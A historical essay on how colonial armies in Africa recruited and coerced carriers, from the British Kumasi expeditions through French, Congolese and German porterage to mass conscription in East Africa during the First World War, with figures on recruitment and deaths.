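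In 1900 the Asante rose against British rule and besieged the garrison at Kumasi. Colonel James Willocks led a relief force into the town on 15 July and fought on until the autumn. In his despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1901), he put the number of carriers at 10,000, "drawn from all parts of Africa". He thanked Sir Frederick Cardew, the governor of Sierra Leone, and Sir Arthur Hardinge, the consul-general at Zanzibar, off the east coast of Africa, for helping to find them.

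It is unclear how many carriers came from each place or how many volunteered. "All parts of Africa" could also include the Gold Coast. The only reason Willocks suggests for looking so far away is that he needed the carriers "at very short notice". That explains why he wanted more sources of labour, but not why the Gold Coast, which had supplied over 14,000 carriers in 1896, could not meet the need this time. The rising may have made people there reluctant to go or harder to recruit.

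British officers also had some experience of carriers from elsewhere. The navy's Kroomen had helped Wolseley in 1874. In 1896 the army brought 400 hammock bearers from Sierra Leone, and Reade rates them more willing and reliable than those enlisted at Cape Coast. Carriers from far away were probably also easier to keep, because someone from Zanzibar could not walk home, while a Fante who deserted in January 1874 might be home within a day or two. Willocks does not give this as a reason, but his officers would have benefited from it.

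Willocks's force had far fewer carriers for its size than the 1896 expedition. He counted at most 280 Europeans and 3,500 African soldiers, which works out to about 2.6 carriers per man. This is probably partly because his force had so few Europeans. The 1896 expedition included about 1,000, and on Reade's figures a British battalion took about three times as many carriers per man for its own baggage and supplies as the constabulary did. The two ratios also measure different things, since Willocks's figures appear to cover everyone who served over several months, while the 1896 figure of 7.3 comes from a single day when the number of carriers was near its highest.

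Willocks praised the transport, but only for the period "since the relief of Kumassi", which suggests that it had worked less well before. Enemy action killed or wounded 45 of his carriers, and 430 died of disease. Smallpox spread among them after August and killed a great many.

### What changed

| | 1873–74 | 1895–96 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | about 3,700, plus African irregulars | about 2,000, plus levies | up to 3,780, plus levies |
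| Carriers | 8,500 planned; 17,000 Fante worked as carriers or road-makers | 14,876 at the peak | 10,000 |
| Main source | Fante towns and villages | Chiefdoms in and around the colony | "All parts of Africa" |
| Method | Wages, then seizure by police and soldiers | Wages, quotas imposed by law, pay withheld | Officials in Sierra Leone and Zanzibar helped to find them |
| Fighting | Heavy from late January | None | Heavy |

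The clearest change between the first two expeditions was in when and how the British used force. In 1874 they first offered wages, then seized people when that failed, by which time the troops were already ashore. In 1895 they made the chiefs responsible for supplying carriers before the main force landed, then used withheld pay and joint responsibility to keep the carriers at work. The new system made it harder for people to refuse or leave, and did not depend on their being more willing to go.

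The lack of fighting, rather than the ordinance and the gangs, could explain much of the smooth march of 1896. Carriers in 1874 had deserted even before they reached the enemy, so the better record on the southern half of the road in 1896 suggests that something other than safety under fire had improved. But even on that stretch, the carriers of 1874 had good reason to expect a battle, because in January the Asante army had only recently left Fante country. In 1896 there were no battles for carriers to hear about.

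Asante had also changed between 1874 and 1896. Manu-Osafo (2021) argues that the kingdom had no standing army and had to compel its subjects to fight when threatened, and he traces its failure to resist in 1896 back to the war of 1874. Reade describes how the kingdom broke up after that war, as some of its member states revolted and civil war followed. Bekwai, one of these states, lay close to the road. Wolseley had attacked its main town in February 1874, but in January 1896 its king asked for British protection, and a British officer went there to raise more carriers. The first expedition may therefore have made transport easier for the second by weakening Asante, regardless of what the British had learned about managing carriers.

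British authority over the coast had grown too. The *Narrative* mentions doubts about whether Britain had a protectorate over the region when the Asante invaded, and notes that Britain had never treated the Fante as British subjects. By 1895 the colonial government could pass a labour law and expect chiefs to obey it. The same law in 1873 might have produced far fewer carriers.

The third expedition is only a limited test of the methods used in 1896. Willocks's transport kept going through months of fighting, but many of his carriers came from distant places, he had few European troops to supply, and he campaigned through the rainy months that the earlier two expeditions had tried to avoid. If his carriers were less likely to desert than the Fante of 1874, their distance from home could explain it as easily as any improvement in organisation.

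## How did conquest in French, Belgian and German Africa use carriers?

Britain's expeditions to Kumasi needed carriers for a few months at most. France, Germany and the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own possession, also had to supply garrisons far inland year after year, often using carriers from the same villages. Fall and Roberts (2019), in *Forced Labour*, write that all colonial armies needed porters, but few people volunteered and most porters were coerced. The degree of force varied considerably, even within a single colony.

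### French columns in Dahomey and Niger

In the autumn of 1892 Colonel Alfred Dodds led a French force of over 2,000 men against the kingdom of Dahomey, now part of Benin. Supported by gunboats, he followed the River Ouémé at first, then turned west and reached the capital, Abomey, in November. Porto-Novo, a coastal kingdom under French protection, supplied carriers. The column had only slightly more carriers than soldiers, whereas the British had over seven for each member of their force at the peak of the 1896 expedition. The river probably explains much of the difference.

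Captains Paul Voulet and Julien Chanoine left the Niger in early 1899 to march east towards Lake Chad. They had fewer than a hundred regular African soldiers, several hundred auxiliaries and about 800 carriers. They had taken most of the carriers by force. Dysentery killed scores of the carriers early on, and the officers raided villages for replacements. They had to find food and water for well over a thousand people in dry country, and they burned villages and killed the inhabitants as they went. When the government sent Lieutenant-Colonel Klobb to take command, Voulet had him shot. The two captains' own soldiers killed them a few days later. There is no reliable total for the carriers who died.

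Armies also drew carriers from "liberty villages", which housed slaves they had taken from African enemies and declared free. Fall and Roberts note that these villages stood along the armies' routes and supplied some porters. People who had lost their homes and depended on the army for protection could presumably not easily refuse.

### The road to Chad

What was left of Voulet's column went on to Lake Chad under new officers. On 22 April 1900 it joined two other French expeditions in defeating Rabah, the ruler of Bornu, at Kousseri. France then had to occupy the country. Cantournet (2001), in *L'axe de ravitaillement du Tchad entre 1900 et 1905*, puts the planned garrison at 700 to 800 soldiers. Their supplies came from the south, through Ubangi-Shari, now the Central African Republic. People had to carry the supplies between the posts of Fort-Sibut and Fort-Crampel, about 100 miles apart,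 because no other transport was usable there.

Wallace's figures for Northern Rhodesia give a rough idea of what this meant. At his ration of 2½ lb a day, 750 soldiers would have eaten about 31 loads of 60 lb daily, or more than 11,000 loads a year. At his pace of 15 miles a day, about 400 carriers would always have been on the road, even if the carriers could get all their food along the way. The soldiers probably got some of their food in Chad, but they also needed ammunition, tools and trade goods.

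The road to Chad needed its 400 carriers indefinitely, while the nearly 15,000 on the Kumasi road in January 1896 finished within a few months. Each of the 11,000 loads took someone away from home for about two weeks, and most carriers had to come from the thinly populated country near the road. Many of the Manja, who lived there, abandoned their villages to avoid the work, which left more of it to those who stayed. Others attacked the guards who came to collect carriers. Officials and guards responded by holding women and children hostage until the men came in.

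Cantournet partly blames the administration. It had too few officials, some of them not very good, and they had to impose carrying on peoples they hardly knew. This led to a long series of more or less bloody incidents. In his view, these might have met with general indifference if officials had not executed a prisoner by tying an explosive charge to his back. The French press took up the story, and the government sent the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza to investigate. His death at Dakar on the way home set off another press campaign and angry debates in parliament.

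Much of the evidence about this road therefore comes from a scandal. Georges Toqué, one of the two officials who stood trial, described the hostage-taking himself, but he had an obvious interest in blaming the system rather than himself. Cantournet thinks that the journalists and deputies were not very scrupulous or objective either, and that their accounts made it almost impossible to establish what had happened. An official had little to gain by inventing practices that implicated his own post, so the hostage-taking and the flight of villagers are easier to accept than any particular number of victims.

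### Two roads round the Congo rapids

Further south, rapids block the River Congo between the sea and the Pool, a broad stretch of water with Brazzaville on one bank and Léopoldville (now Kinshasa) on the other. Ayimpam (2006) traces the trade routes round these rapids back to about the sixteenth century in *Vie matérielle, échanges et capitalisme sur la rive méridionale du Pool*. In the 1880s and 1890s, carriers for the French walked from Loango, on the coast, to Brazzaville, while those working for the Free State walked from Matadi, at the foot of the rapids, to Léopoldville.

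A French complaint in entreprises-coloniales.fr's *Mission Marchand* describes conditions on the Loango road, where the authorities had given a contractor the right to requisition porters in the villages. The lieutenant governor allowed the porters 30 days to carry loads of 30 to 40 kg (66 to 88 lb) the 500 kilometres to Brazzaville. Anyone who arrived late had to do a number of days' forced labour. The writer was not surprised that people treated like this had revolted.

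The 30 days that the complaint calls a very short time work out at about 17 kilometres a day, much the same as the German timetables in East Africa required. But the heaviest loads were about a third above the German limit of 65 lb. An old account quoted by ADIAC, a Congolese news agency, describes a scramble in which the strongest porters grabbed the lightest loads and the weakest got what was left.

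This account also shows how easily traffic on the road could stop. Smallpox broke out at Loango at the start of every dry season and interrupted it. In about 1893–94 a man named Mafouque Dendé cut the road, and the authorities needed 116 militiamen to defeat him. The account calls him a brigand, but where a contractor could seize porters from their villages, some of the people whom officials called brigands may have been resisting these seizures.

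On the Free State's side, much of the early carrying was for steamers. Above the rapids, the Congo and its tributaries form a huge network of navigable rivers, but every steamer had to come from Europe in pieces and go round the rapids overland. *Les débuts de la navigation à vapeur sur le Haut-Congo (1882-1898)* (Geladé 2002) describes how the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, working for Leopold, moved the first two. His workers bridged rivers and blew up rocks to make a road for wagons, and teams of 150 to 200 men hauled the hulls. They took nearly a year to reach Isangila, the first station above the lowest rapids. A third boat, the eight-tonne *AIA*, travelled mostly in loads of 30 kg, with its boiler on a wagon. It left the lower river in December 1881 and reached Léopoldville the following November.

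The steamers then created more work for carriers. The largest in use before 1898 normally held 35 tonnes of cargo, so filling one with goods from the coast took nearly 1,200 loads of 30 kg. By the early 1890s carriers were taking tens of thousands of loads up the road each year.

In 1884 the main route moved from the north bank of the river to the south. The ground there was less steep, and goods no longer had to go part of the way by boat. Geladé also attributes the move to the south bank's larger population, which made it easier to recruit carriers. Even so, steamer parts sometimes sat in a warehouse on the lower river for many months while agents tried to assemble a caravan.

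Edmond Picard, a Belgian senator who visited the Congo in 1896, met thousands of porters on the road, many of them sick and underfed. He wrote that either the state requisitioned them using its armed force or chiefs handed them over and kept their wages, and that they died on the road or after they got home. His account is valuable because he generally favoured colonisation. But he was only passing through, and could not have counted the dead or followed the porters back to their villages.

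No reliable death toll exists for the Matadi road. Most of the Free State's official archives were destroyed, as Geladé notes, and the surviving published sources are all European. They include travellers' memoirs, missionary magazines and a geographical journal that promoted Leopold's colonial project.

Belgium's parliament had a chance to examine the use of carriers in 1895, when a technical commission inspected the unfinished railway from Matadi to Léopoldville. In its report, printed in the Chambre des Représentants' *Rapports de la Commission technique et du géologue adjoint à la Commission* (1896), the commission said it had generally avoided several important questions because they were still open to debate, including how the railway would affect the peoples from whom the porters came. It reported at length on the ballast, which extended as far as kilometre 115 by the middle of 1895.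 Beyond the end of the line, people still had to carry everything along the road to the Pool.

The railway reached Léopoldville in 1898, replacing the caravan road and making it possible to bring in larger steamers. Carrying continued elsewhere in the Congo, wherever goods had to travel away from the railway and navigable rivers.

### Hired and conscripted porters in German East Africa

German officials tried to replace porters with pack and draught animals, and even tried to domesticate zebras, but Greiner reports that all these experiments failed. Railways were slow to arrive because money was short. By 1900 the colony had more than 20 inland stations, and porters had to supply them.

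The government's depot in Dar es Salaam regularly employed experienced porters for journeys from the coast, about 2,000 in 1896 and 3,000 in 1899. They carried official parcels and supplies to the stations and worked for scientific expeditions.

By 1906 the government had issued timetables for about 170 routes. The journey from Dar es Salaam to Ujiji, on Lake Tanganyika, was supposed to take 65 days, so porters depended on the villages along the road for food.

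Official caravans were damaging that supply. In October 1895 the administration acknowledged that soldiers and its own porters were mainly responsible for the devastation along the caravan routes. Porters in trade caravans had stolen food too, but porters who travelled with soldiers could rob a village with less fear, because villagers who fought back might have to face the escort or the nearest garrison. Some of the men who robbed villages had themselves been forced into service.

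Around the inland stations, officials relied mainly on labour that villagers owed the state as a kind of tribute. Chiefs, village headmen and *maakida*, the Swahili-speaking agents whom the Germans appointed, had to round people up. Officials took a chief's failure to supply porters as proof of weakness and often punished him for it. The British had also relied on chiefs in the Gold Coast in 1895, but they paid those who supervised the work.

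Taxation seems to have played only a small part in recruiting carriers. In 1898 the government introduced an annual tax on houses and huts, and decreed that people who failed to pay could be made to work for the government. Greiner found only a few inland officials, in the districts of Bismarckburg and Bukoba, who let taxpayers carry loads instead of paying.

When officials needed porters quickly, they sent soldiers into nearby villages to seize men. The men carried the loads to the edge of the district, where forced workers from the next district took over. This kept each journey fairly short, but everyone living near a main road could expect to be called on repeatedly. In the Langenburg district, in the south-west, the raids were so common that missionaries gave their servants letters to show to the soldiers. The missionaries wrote these letters for a practical purpose and not to persuade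 readers in Europe, so they are good evidence that people risked being seized at random, though not of how many people the soldiers took.

### German columns at war

Columns on campaign usually got their porters by threat or by force. During an expedition to Lake Nyasa in the early 1890s, the officer Theodor Bumiller summoned Merere, chief of the Sangu, and warned that he could not guarantee what would happen if Merere did not come. Merere had to supply porters. They deserted a few days later, and the expedition went back to his capital and demanded more. Silimu bin Abakari, Bumiller's servant from the Comoros, described these events in an account of the journey that he later published.

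Lieutenant Tom Prince, who fought the Hehe, chained his conscripted porters together to prevent desertion, although he knew that they would have no chance if the enemy attacked. Soon after the Hehe ambush near Iringa in August 1891, the army adopted a formation called the *Knäuel*, or tangle, in which the soldiers formed a square around the porters and their loads. This gave some protection to the porters, whom the army had its own reasons to protect because they carried its ammunition and food.

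At other times officers deliberately sent porters into danger. On 10 June 1892 the forces of Meli, a chief at Moshi on Mount Kilimanjaro, defeated a German column and killed 22 of its African soldiers. During the battle, porters went forward under fire to bring back a cannon and the bodies of dead Germans. An officer named Barthel wrote in his official report that the men carrying the gun carriage were shot first, and then those carrying the barrel. He ended the passage, "All loads were lost". Greiner reads this as showing that Barthel cared about the lost loads but not about the porters.

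Historian Erick Mann estimates that 800 to 1,100 porters were killed or wounded during the German conquest, almost as many as the number of soldiers killed or wounded. The 200 porters killed near Iringa would account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of that total. It is unclear how many killings away from the battlefield the estimate includes. In April 1893 an army doctor, Julius Schwesinger, caught his porters stealing from a village and ordered his men to fire three volleys at them, killing six. After a sergeant, Josef Weinberger, refused to hang four others, Schwesinger had them shot without questioning them. The account comes from Weinberger's own writings.

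Forced carrying was one of the grievances behind the Maji Maji War of 1905–07. Greiner does not say how many porters served on the German side. The official count of porter deaths was 66, slightly below that for African soldiers, but he thinks it very likely that the real number was much higher because columns sometimes left slow or weak porters behind to die. Rudolf von Hirsch, an officer in the war, wrote to his parents that three of his porters had sat down exhausted in a swamp at nightfall, after ten hours of marching, and drowned in their sleep.

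Selemani Msiwanda, another of the people historians interviewed in the 1960s, described women coming out to meet a caravan as it approached a town. Some were glad to see their husbands, while others mourned because their husbands were missing and nobody could explain where they were. Such memories suggest how a death could go unrecorded, if even the man's wife could not find out what had happened to him. After some sixty years, the memories cannot provide dates or totals.

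### When wages were enough

The German coast is the clearest case of wages bringing in enough carriers. The government there could hire from a large, skilled workforce, it paid well, and most of the work was on established routes away from the fighting. But even where a porter trade existed, governments did not always pay enough to attract its workers. Carriers had walked between the Atlantic coast and the Pool for centuries, yet both the French and the Free State used force to get them.

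Officials could recruit carriers through chiefs where they had a permanent post nearby and could punish a chief who refused. This took fewer soldiers than raiding villages, but it let officials ignore how the chief found people and what happened to their pay. It also failed when people moved out of reach, as many Manja did.

Columns on the march were the most likely to seize people outright, because they needed carriers at once, often in places where they had no hold over the local chiefs. Many of their officers also did not expect to return to the same villages. Garrisons had to keep going back to the same villages for carriers, but judging by the road to Chad, this did little to restrain them when soldiers further up the line were waiting for supplies.

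By 1909 the German army had decided it needed some permanent carriers of its own. It attached 50 professional porters to each of its 14 companies in East Africa, 700 in all.

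## How did the First World War turn carrying into mass conscription?

When war broke out in August 1914, the German army in East Africa had a small transport force of 700 professional porters attached to its companies, while the British across the border had none. British planners had chosen an invasion route from Voi to Moshi in 1897, but Hodges found that nobody had planned a transport or labour corps to follow the troops.

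According to the Africa Research Institute, the campaign eventually spread over 750,000 square miles, and the Allies sent 150,000 troops against a German force that never exceeded 25,000. Pesek, in *Afrikanische Träger im Ersten Weltkrieg*, argues that the British and Belgians could seldom use their greater numbers in battle because they were always short of carriers.

At first the British did not expect to need many carriers, because they hoped to win quickly by landing on the coast and seizing the main towns. The Germans defeated them at Tanga in November 1914, and the British did not launch a large overland offensive until 16 months later.

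### The first recruits

Oscar Watkins, a district commissioner in the East Africa Protectorate and a veteran of the Boer War, had to improvise a Carrier Corps. It had nine units, each nominally of 1,000 men. In 1914 it had about 5,000 men from the Protectorate and 3,576 from Uganda. In December the Ugandans got a separate organisation, and Watkins's men became the Carrier Section of a new East African Transport Corps.

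Officials had no agreed way of finding carriers. On 1 December 1914 Charles Hobley, who ran the coastal province, simply asked a subordinate to find a hundred able-bodied men. In *Carrier Corps Recruitment in the British East Africa Protectorate 1914–1918*, Savage and Munro (1966) describe confusion over how much compulsion officials could use. According to the 1914–15 annual report for South Kavirondo, a district near Lake Victoria, "the young men have been rounded up during the night". Pesek writes that recruiters also hunted for "vagabonds" in the towns, and that some officials called men to a meeting or to ordinary government work, then sent them to the front.

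On the coast the army tried to attract experienced porters with money. In March 1915 it fixed their wage at Rs 15 a month, with rations, and headmen got Rs 20. Other employers were unhappy. The Director of Surveys complained that he paid men with seven years' experience Rs 10, and that others were "wholly satisfied" with Rs 8. In the port of Malindi the going rate without rations was Rs 12 for Swahili or Nyamwezi workers and Rs 8 to 10 for Nyika or Kikuyu.

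In June 1915, after several former German soldiers whom the army had hired as machine-gun porters deserted with their guns, Hobley told his officials to stop recruiting Africans from German East Africa who lived in the Protectorate. The army thus lost access to some of the most experienced carriers, including the Nyamwezi, whose caravans had dominated the central trade route.

### The ordinance of 1915

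White settlers and their newspapers attacked the government's handling of recruitment. Savage and Munro see this as part of a larger settler campaign for more say in the war and more control over African labour. The government responded with the Native Followers Recruitment Ordinance. Hodges dates it to August 1915, but the text in the East Africa Protectorate's *Ordinances and Regulations* (1915) is dated 4 September.

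The short ordinance left the selection of carriers to African officials. A district commissioner decided how many men he wanted and told a headman, or one of the Muslim officials who governed parts of the coast, to find them. The headman could order any able-bodied man in his area who looked younger than 35 to serve. If an area had no headman, the commissioner could pick the men himself. The ordinance set no limit on how many men a commissioner could demand, and it was to last as long as the war.

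A man who refused to go faced up to two months in prison, a fine of up to Rs 75, or both. The maximum penalties for a headman who failed to carry out his instructions were six months and Rs 300. Where a council of elders did the headman's job, a court could punish every member who could not show that he was in no way responsible for the failure. These penalties gave headmen a strong reason to fill their quotas by any means.

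On 28 September the governor set the pay of men conscripted under the ordinance at Rs 5 a month with rations, rising to Rs 6 after three months. The maximum fine for refusing was therefore more than a year's pay, and the fine for a headman was more than four years' pay for a carrier. The new rate came from the War Council, a mainly settler body. Hobley questioned it because the council was only supposed to give advice, but the governor had already adopted it.

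The rule let the army pay more for special duties and did not apply to men already conscripted under the ordinance. This may explain why Pesek reports carriers earning up to Rs 15 in early 1916. Gun porters and stretcher bearers could earn that much, but an ordinary new conscript could not.

In December the Protectorate also introduced conscription for Europeans and Asians. The law required the War Council, which chose these men, to consider the needs of civilian life and each man's circumstances. It also allowed the government to conscript Africans as soldiers, but through the procedure already used for carriers, which had no such requirement.

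London paid little attention to any of this. According to Hansard (1917), the record of debates in the British parliament, an MP asked in July 1917 whether the government would pass a law to regulate compulsory recruiting in East Africa. Ian Macpherson, a junior war minister, corrected an answer he had given three days earlier and said that the Protectorate had had such a law since 1915. He did not know whether the neighbouring protectorates had one, and saw no need for one because he understood that the system was "working quite smoothly". At the time, officials in East Africa were running out of fit men to conscript.

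### Longer supply lines

In February 1916, a few weeks before the invasion of German East Africa, the army moved the carriers from the Transport Corps to a new Military Labour Bureau directed by Watkins, partly because many of them did work other than transport. By March he had about 30,000 carriers.

The army was also building a railway from Voi to Moshi. About 2,500 men from the Taita district worked on it, and the army seems to have kept them until the end of the war for the skills they had learned. Some went on to build a tramway inland from Kilwa, far to the south. They do not appear in Watkins's figures.

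Until the invasion, carriers from the Protectorate had usually served for six to nine months and stayed fairly near home. Smuts then advanced quickly, and by the middle of the year the Allies had reached the Central Railway, which ran from Dar es Salaam to Lake Tanganyika. The Germans were retreating south, stripping the country of food and wrecking bridges and railway lines. Every advance lengthened the British supply line, and exceptional rain in 1916 and 1917 made it harder to use lorries. Carriers from the Protectorate no longer knew when they would go home.

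The conquered districts gave the British a new source of labour. By the end of 1916 the Bureau had recruited 78,172 people in German East Africa, almost as many as the 81,338 it had recruited in the Protectorate since the war began. But nearly 100,000 of these 160,000 people had already died, deserted or been discharged.

Watkins also had trouble controlling what happened to the carriers once they joined the troops. Officers outside the Bureau ignored the General Staff's rules on how to treat them, and in April 1917 a brigadier-general tried to change their rations. Watkins was responsible for more than 100,000 people but never rose above lieutenant-colonel, though he asked for promotion to full colonel in 1918.

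### The mass levy of 1917

General Reginald Hoskins, who took over from Smuts in January 1917, wanted to attack again. According to Pesek, he asked for 15,000 new carriers a month just to replace losses. The General Staff set a total of 160,000. Watkins told them this was unrealistic.

At Hoskins's request, the government put John Ainsworth in charge of the recruitment drive, which began in March. Ainsworth ran Nyanza, the province around the eastern shore of Lake Victoria, and had a reputation as the leading expert on labour in East Africa. Nyanza had a large population and an efficient administration, and over the whole war it supplied about half of the Protectorate's carriers.

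The figures that Hodges takes from Watkins's final report show what happened next:

| | 31 March 1917 | 30 June 1917 | 30 November 1917 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recruited so far in the East Africa Protectorate | 100,921 | 145,432 | 159,049 |
| Recruited so far in German East Africa | 108,954 | 128,057 | 167,675 |
| In the field, from the East Africa Protectorate | 40,065 | 66,452 | 51,394 |
| In the field, from German East Africa | 35,897 | 38,652 | 54,504 |

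Between April and June the Protectorate alone supplied 44,511 carriers, or almost exactly the 15,000 a month that Hoskins had wanted. It could not keep this up, and over the next five months it supplied fewer than 14,000. Recruitment in German East Africa rose as the Protectorate's fell.

The levy also had to make up for heavy losses. During the three months in which the Protectorate supplied 44,511 new carriers, the number it had in the field rose by only about 26,000. Some of the new carriers may still have been in depots, but most of the gap of about 18,000 was probably due to carriers who had died, deserted or gone home.

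By May one official thought the Mombasa district was already "swept fairly clean". Many of the men chiefs brought in were unfit, and Ainsworth wrote that their poor physique "has been a revelation to me". Some who failed the medical examination for carriers had to do ordinary labour instead, such as road work in Jubaland, in the north-east.

Doctors rejected an even higher share of men in Uganda, about 34,500 of the 42,000 they saw, or more than four in five. The levy there covered only the Eastern Province, where people ate grain and so might cope better with army rations than the plantain-eating peoples further west. H. R. Wallis, the acting governor, argued that Uganda needed workers to grow cotton for the war effort. The Colonial Office and General van Deventer, who replaced Hoskins in May, both accused him of holding back. Wallis reported 5,763 carriers from the levy, while Watkins's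 books listed 11,936 carriers, gun porters and medical staff from Uganda.

The government ended the levy in August, partly because it feared risings and partly because no fit men were left in the Protectorate or Uganda. Hodges puts the final total at just under 120,000. Watkins's figures for new recruits from the two territories add up to fewer than 90,000, even for the whole period from January to November. Hodges's total must therefore include other people, perhaps those rejected as carriers but given other work, or recruits from German East Africa.

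Some carriers from the Protectorate were recruited outside the chiefs' quotas. The Kikuyu Mission Volunteers served as a separate unit from April 1917 to January 1918, though they had numbers on Watkins's books like other carriers. Arabs were exempt. Hobley proposed conscripting them as carriers in June 1917, but the government refused because they claimed a different status from other Africans.

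### Discs, fingerprints and pay

Much of what historians know about the carriers comes from the pay office. Before 1916 a man could enlist under one name, leave, and join another unit under a different name. The Bureau made this harder by paying only people on its books, each of whom had a depot number and an identity disc, or *kipande*. It also set up a fingerprint section and a statistical section, which issued lists of the dead.

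Relatives could collect a dead man's pay and belongings only if his name was on one of these lists. The district commissioner then called them to a meeting. Two former carriers from Machakos told Hodges that the wife of a man named Kyethe went to the meeting in tears. A friend had already told her that her husband had died of dysentery, but she had not believed it. She received his money. When the army did not know what had happened to a man, his family usually got nothing.

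Casual labourers were outside this system. In German East Africa, officials made short agreements with chiefs and headmen, who supplied people for a specific job. Each person worked on a card valid for up to 30 days. Many cleaned up Dar es Salaam and other towns, while others took over from regular carriers on the roads to the front. Someone who came back for another 30 days could be counted again in the totals.

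In March 1918 the Bureau became the Military Labour Corps. The army later accepted Watkins's report on it as a model for any future war, and Kenya's government copied the instructions for carrier officers almost word for word into its peacetime rules for managing labour.

### How many people served?

Hodges counts 56,761 African troops, a partly estimated figure, and 932,424 followers. The follower count excludes 120,000 "job porters" in Uganda, whom he presumably includes when he writes of more than a million. Hay and Burke (2025), in *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18*, re-examined many of the same records for the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, which commemorates the war dead of the British Empire. Their total is lower, at 647,343, mainly because they left out casual labour.

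| Where they were recruited | Hodges | Hay and Burke |
|---|---:|---:|
| East Africa Protectorate | 190,150 | 186,689 |
| Uganda | 57,306 | 64,922 |
| German East Africa and Zanzibar | 330,702 | 204,858 |
| Portuguese East Africa (now Mozambique) | 90,014 | 10,931 |
| Nyasaland | 196,914 | 138,943 |
| Northern Rhodesia | 56,000 | 41,000 |
| Elsewhere | 11,338 | not included |
| **Total** | **932,424** | **647,343** |

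The two counts are close for the East Africa Protectorate, where most followers were regular carriers. They differ most for German and Portuguese East Africa, where casual labourers made up much of the total. For Northern Rhodesia, Hay and Burke count only carriers who served with the troops outside the territory.

Neither total is a count of individuals, and the difference can be large. In Nyasaland, a government handbook of 1922 reported that 191,200 people had served as followers, and that counting them each time they served would raise the figure to 257,250. But in January 1919 the acting governor had reported that the total of around 200,000 already counted people each time they served. He wrote that most had served twice and some three times or more, so the number of individuals was probably about half the total.

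The two accounts give different pictures of how many of Nyasaland's roughly 250,000 available men served in the war. Hodges, following the handbook, concludes that over 83 per cent served as soldiers or followers. If the acting governor was right, there were about 100,000 followers and nearly 19,000 soldiers, slightly less than half of the available men. He reported only two months after the war and explained how the double counting arose, so his account is probably more reliable, but he was still estimating.

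Nyasaland's figures also include 56,709 men, women and children who cut wood, carried food locally or did similar jobs for only a few days at a time. Hay and Burke leave them out because the authorities regarded this as ordinary civilian employment. The remaining 138,943 were 43,809 front-line carriers and 95,134 people who worked on the supply lines and roads, and some of them may still be counted twice.

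Northern Rhodesia's figures clearly count some men more than once. Records show 312,891 engagements of carriers between 1914 and 1917, mostly from the north-east, which had only 119,606 males, including the old and infirm.

Repeat service was probably less common among regular carriers from the East Africa Protectorate. Many came home too ill to pass another medical, and Hodges found little evidence that people enlisted twice. One of the roughly sixty men he interviewed, Marius Ng'ang'a Karatu, went out with ox wagons in 1914 and was a follower in the advance on Moshi. He deserted at Moshi, but the army caught him, caned him and kept him in service, and he ended the war as a medical dresser in Dar es Salaam. Hay and Burke are less sure that repeat service was rare, because conscripts reportedly gave false names and could have served and deserted several times.

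Hodges believes that officials took nearly every able-bodied man they could find in the Protectorate's four recruiting provinces. These provinces had about 2.4 million people, so if half were male, the followers amounted to about one in six males of all ages. His claim is plausible, since recruiters wanted men under 35 and doctors rejected many of them.

The number serving at any one time was much smaller. According to Hansard (1919), Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for War, told parliament in June 1919 that the Carrier Corps had at most about 137,000 Africans on its strength at one time, but he had no figure for total enrolment. The corps registered 394,880 people between 1914 and 1918, excluding some of the earliest recruits, which is almost three times its peak strength. Most of the other followers in Hodges's table worked for Northey's force in the south, for Uganda's separate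 transport corps or as casual labourers.

Pesek's figure of about 180,000 carriers for more than 60,000 British troops in mid-1917 is higher than Churchill's 137,000. The two may be compatible, because Northey's force had 30,000 carriers of its own late that year, and adding them to Churchill's figure would make up most of the difference.

### The German, Belgian and Portuguese armies

The Germans began the war with several advantages in finding carriers. About 20,000 Africans in their colony had worked as professional porters in 1913. The authorities had also recently registered plantation workers, and when European plantations closed at the start of the war, the army took over their labour. At first it offered contracts, as before the war, but it increasingly used force as its needs grew. At Morogoro, on the Central Railway, up to 20,000 carriers lived in a hundred huts with corrugated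 iron roofs, and epidemics broke out within weeks.

In March 1916, when the German army was at its largest, it had 12,100 African soldiers and 45,000 carriers and other followers, or nearly four for each soldier. Then it lost the railway and its depots. From late 1916 German commanders sent parties ahead of the columns to find food and people. These parties surrounded villages at night and took anyone who could walk. They tied their captives together by the neck and kept them overnight in pens made of thorn bushes. The Germans also forced Indian and African prisoners of war to carry loads. Since the British conscripted people in the same country, many villagers must have carried for both armies.

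Belgium had to move its army more than 1,000 kilometres across the Congo before it could attack. Pesek reports that the Belgians used over 139,000 carriers to take troops and equipment to Lake Tanganyika, and perhaps 260,000 during the whole war. Chiefs who feared losing their people's support often sent boys and the sick. The king of Rwanda promised another 5,000 carriers in 1916, when Belgian officers suspected him of favouring the Germans and he needed to keep his throne. Belgian columns still seized people from Rwandan villages as they passed.

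Even so, the Belgians relied heavily on Uganda. The British lent them a corps there that eventually took in 8,429 carriers, and most of the 120,000 job porters probably came from south-west Uganda to move food and Belgian munitions. Hodges calculates that over 70 per cent of the carriers recruited in Uganda worked for the Belgians. At any one time, Belgium had only 10,000 to 15,000 carriers with its 9,000 African soldiers, but that figure excludes much of the labour that supplied them. Hodges suspects that the Belgians saw little reason to do more, since they were unlikely to keep most of the land they conquered.

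1914-1918-online notes that all the armies in East Africa conscripted carriers. In northern Mozambique, people had to serve both Portugal and Britain. When the Germans crossed into the Portuguese colony in November 1917, the British followed and set up supply lines inland from Port Amelia and elsewhere on the coast. Their carrier officers recruited local people as they advanced. Almost 80,000 of the 90,014 engagements there were for casual labour.

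### West African carriers

Britain, France and Belgium also used carriers to conquer Cameroon, a German colony in West Africa, between 1914 and early 1916. Britain then sent West African troops and carriers to East Africa. Hodges lists 5,014 followers from Sierra Leone, 4,799 from Nigeria, 381 from the Gold Coast and 37 from the Gambia.

Pesek gives much higher figures for East Africa, including 28,313 carriers from Nigeria and 11,918 from Sierra Leone. These figures may include carriers who served in Cameroon. Even on the lower figures, over 10,000 West Africans served in East Africa, and some of them supported the troops in the heaviest fighting of the campaign, inland from Lindi in late 1917.

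## How many carriers died, and of what?

The Military Labour Bureau's pay records are the main evidence for how many of its carriers died. Hay and Burke used these and other official papers to estimate that 88,285 East Africans died in British service during the campaign. About 83,000 were carriers or other followers, and the rest were soldiers. Disease killed nearly all the followers for whom officials recorded a cause of death. There is no comparable figure for people who died carrying for the Germans.

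### The official count

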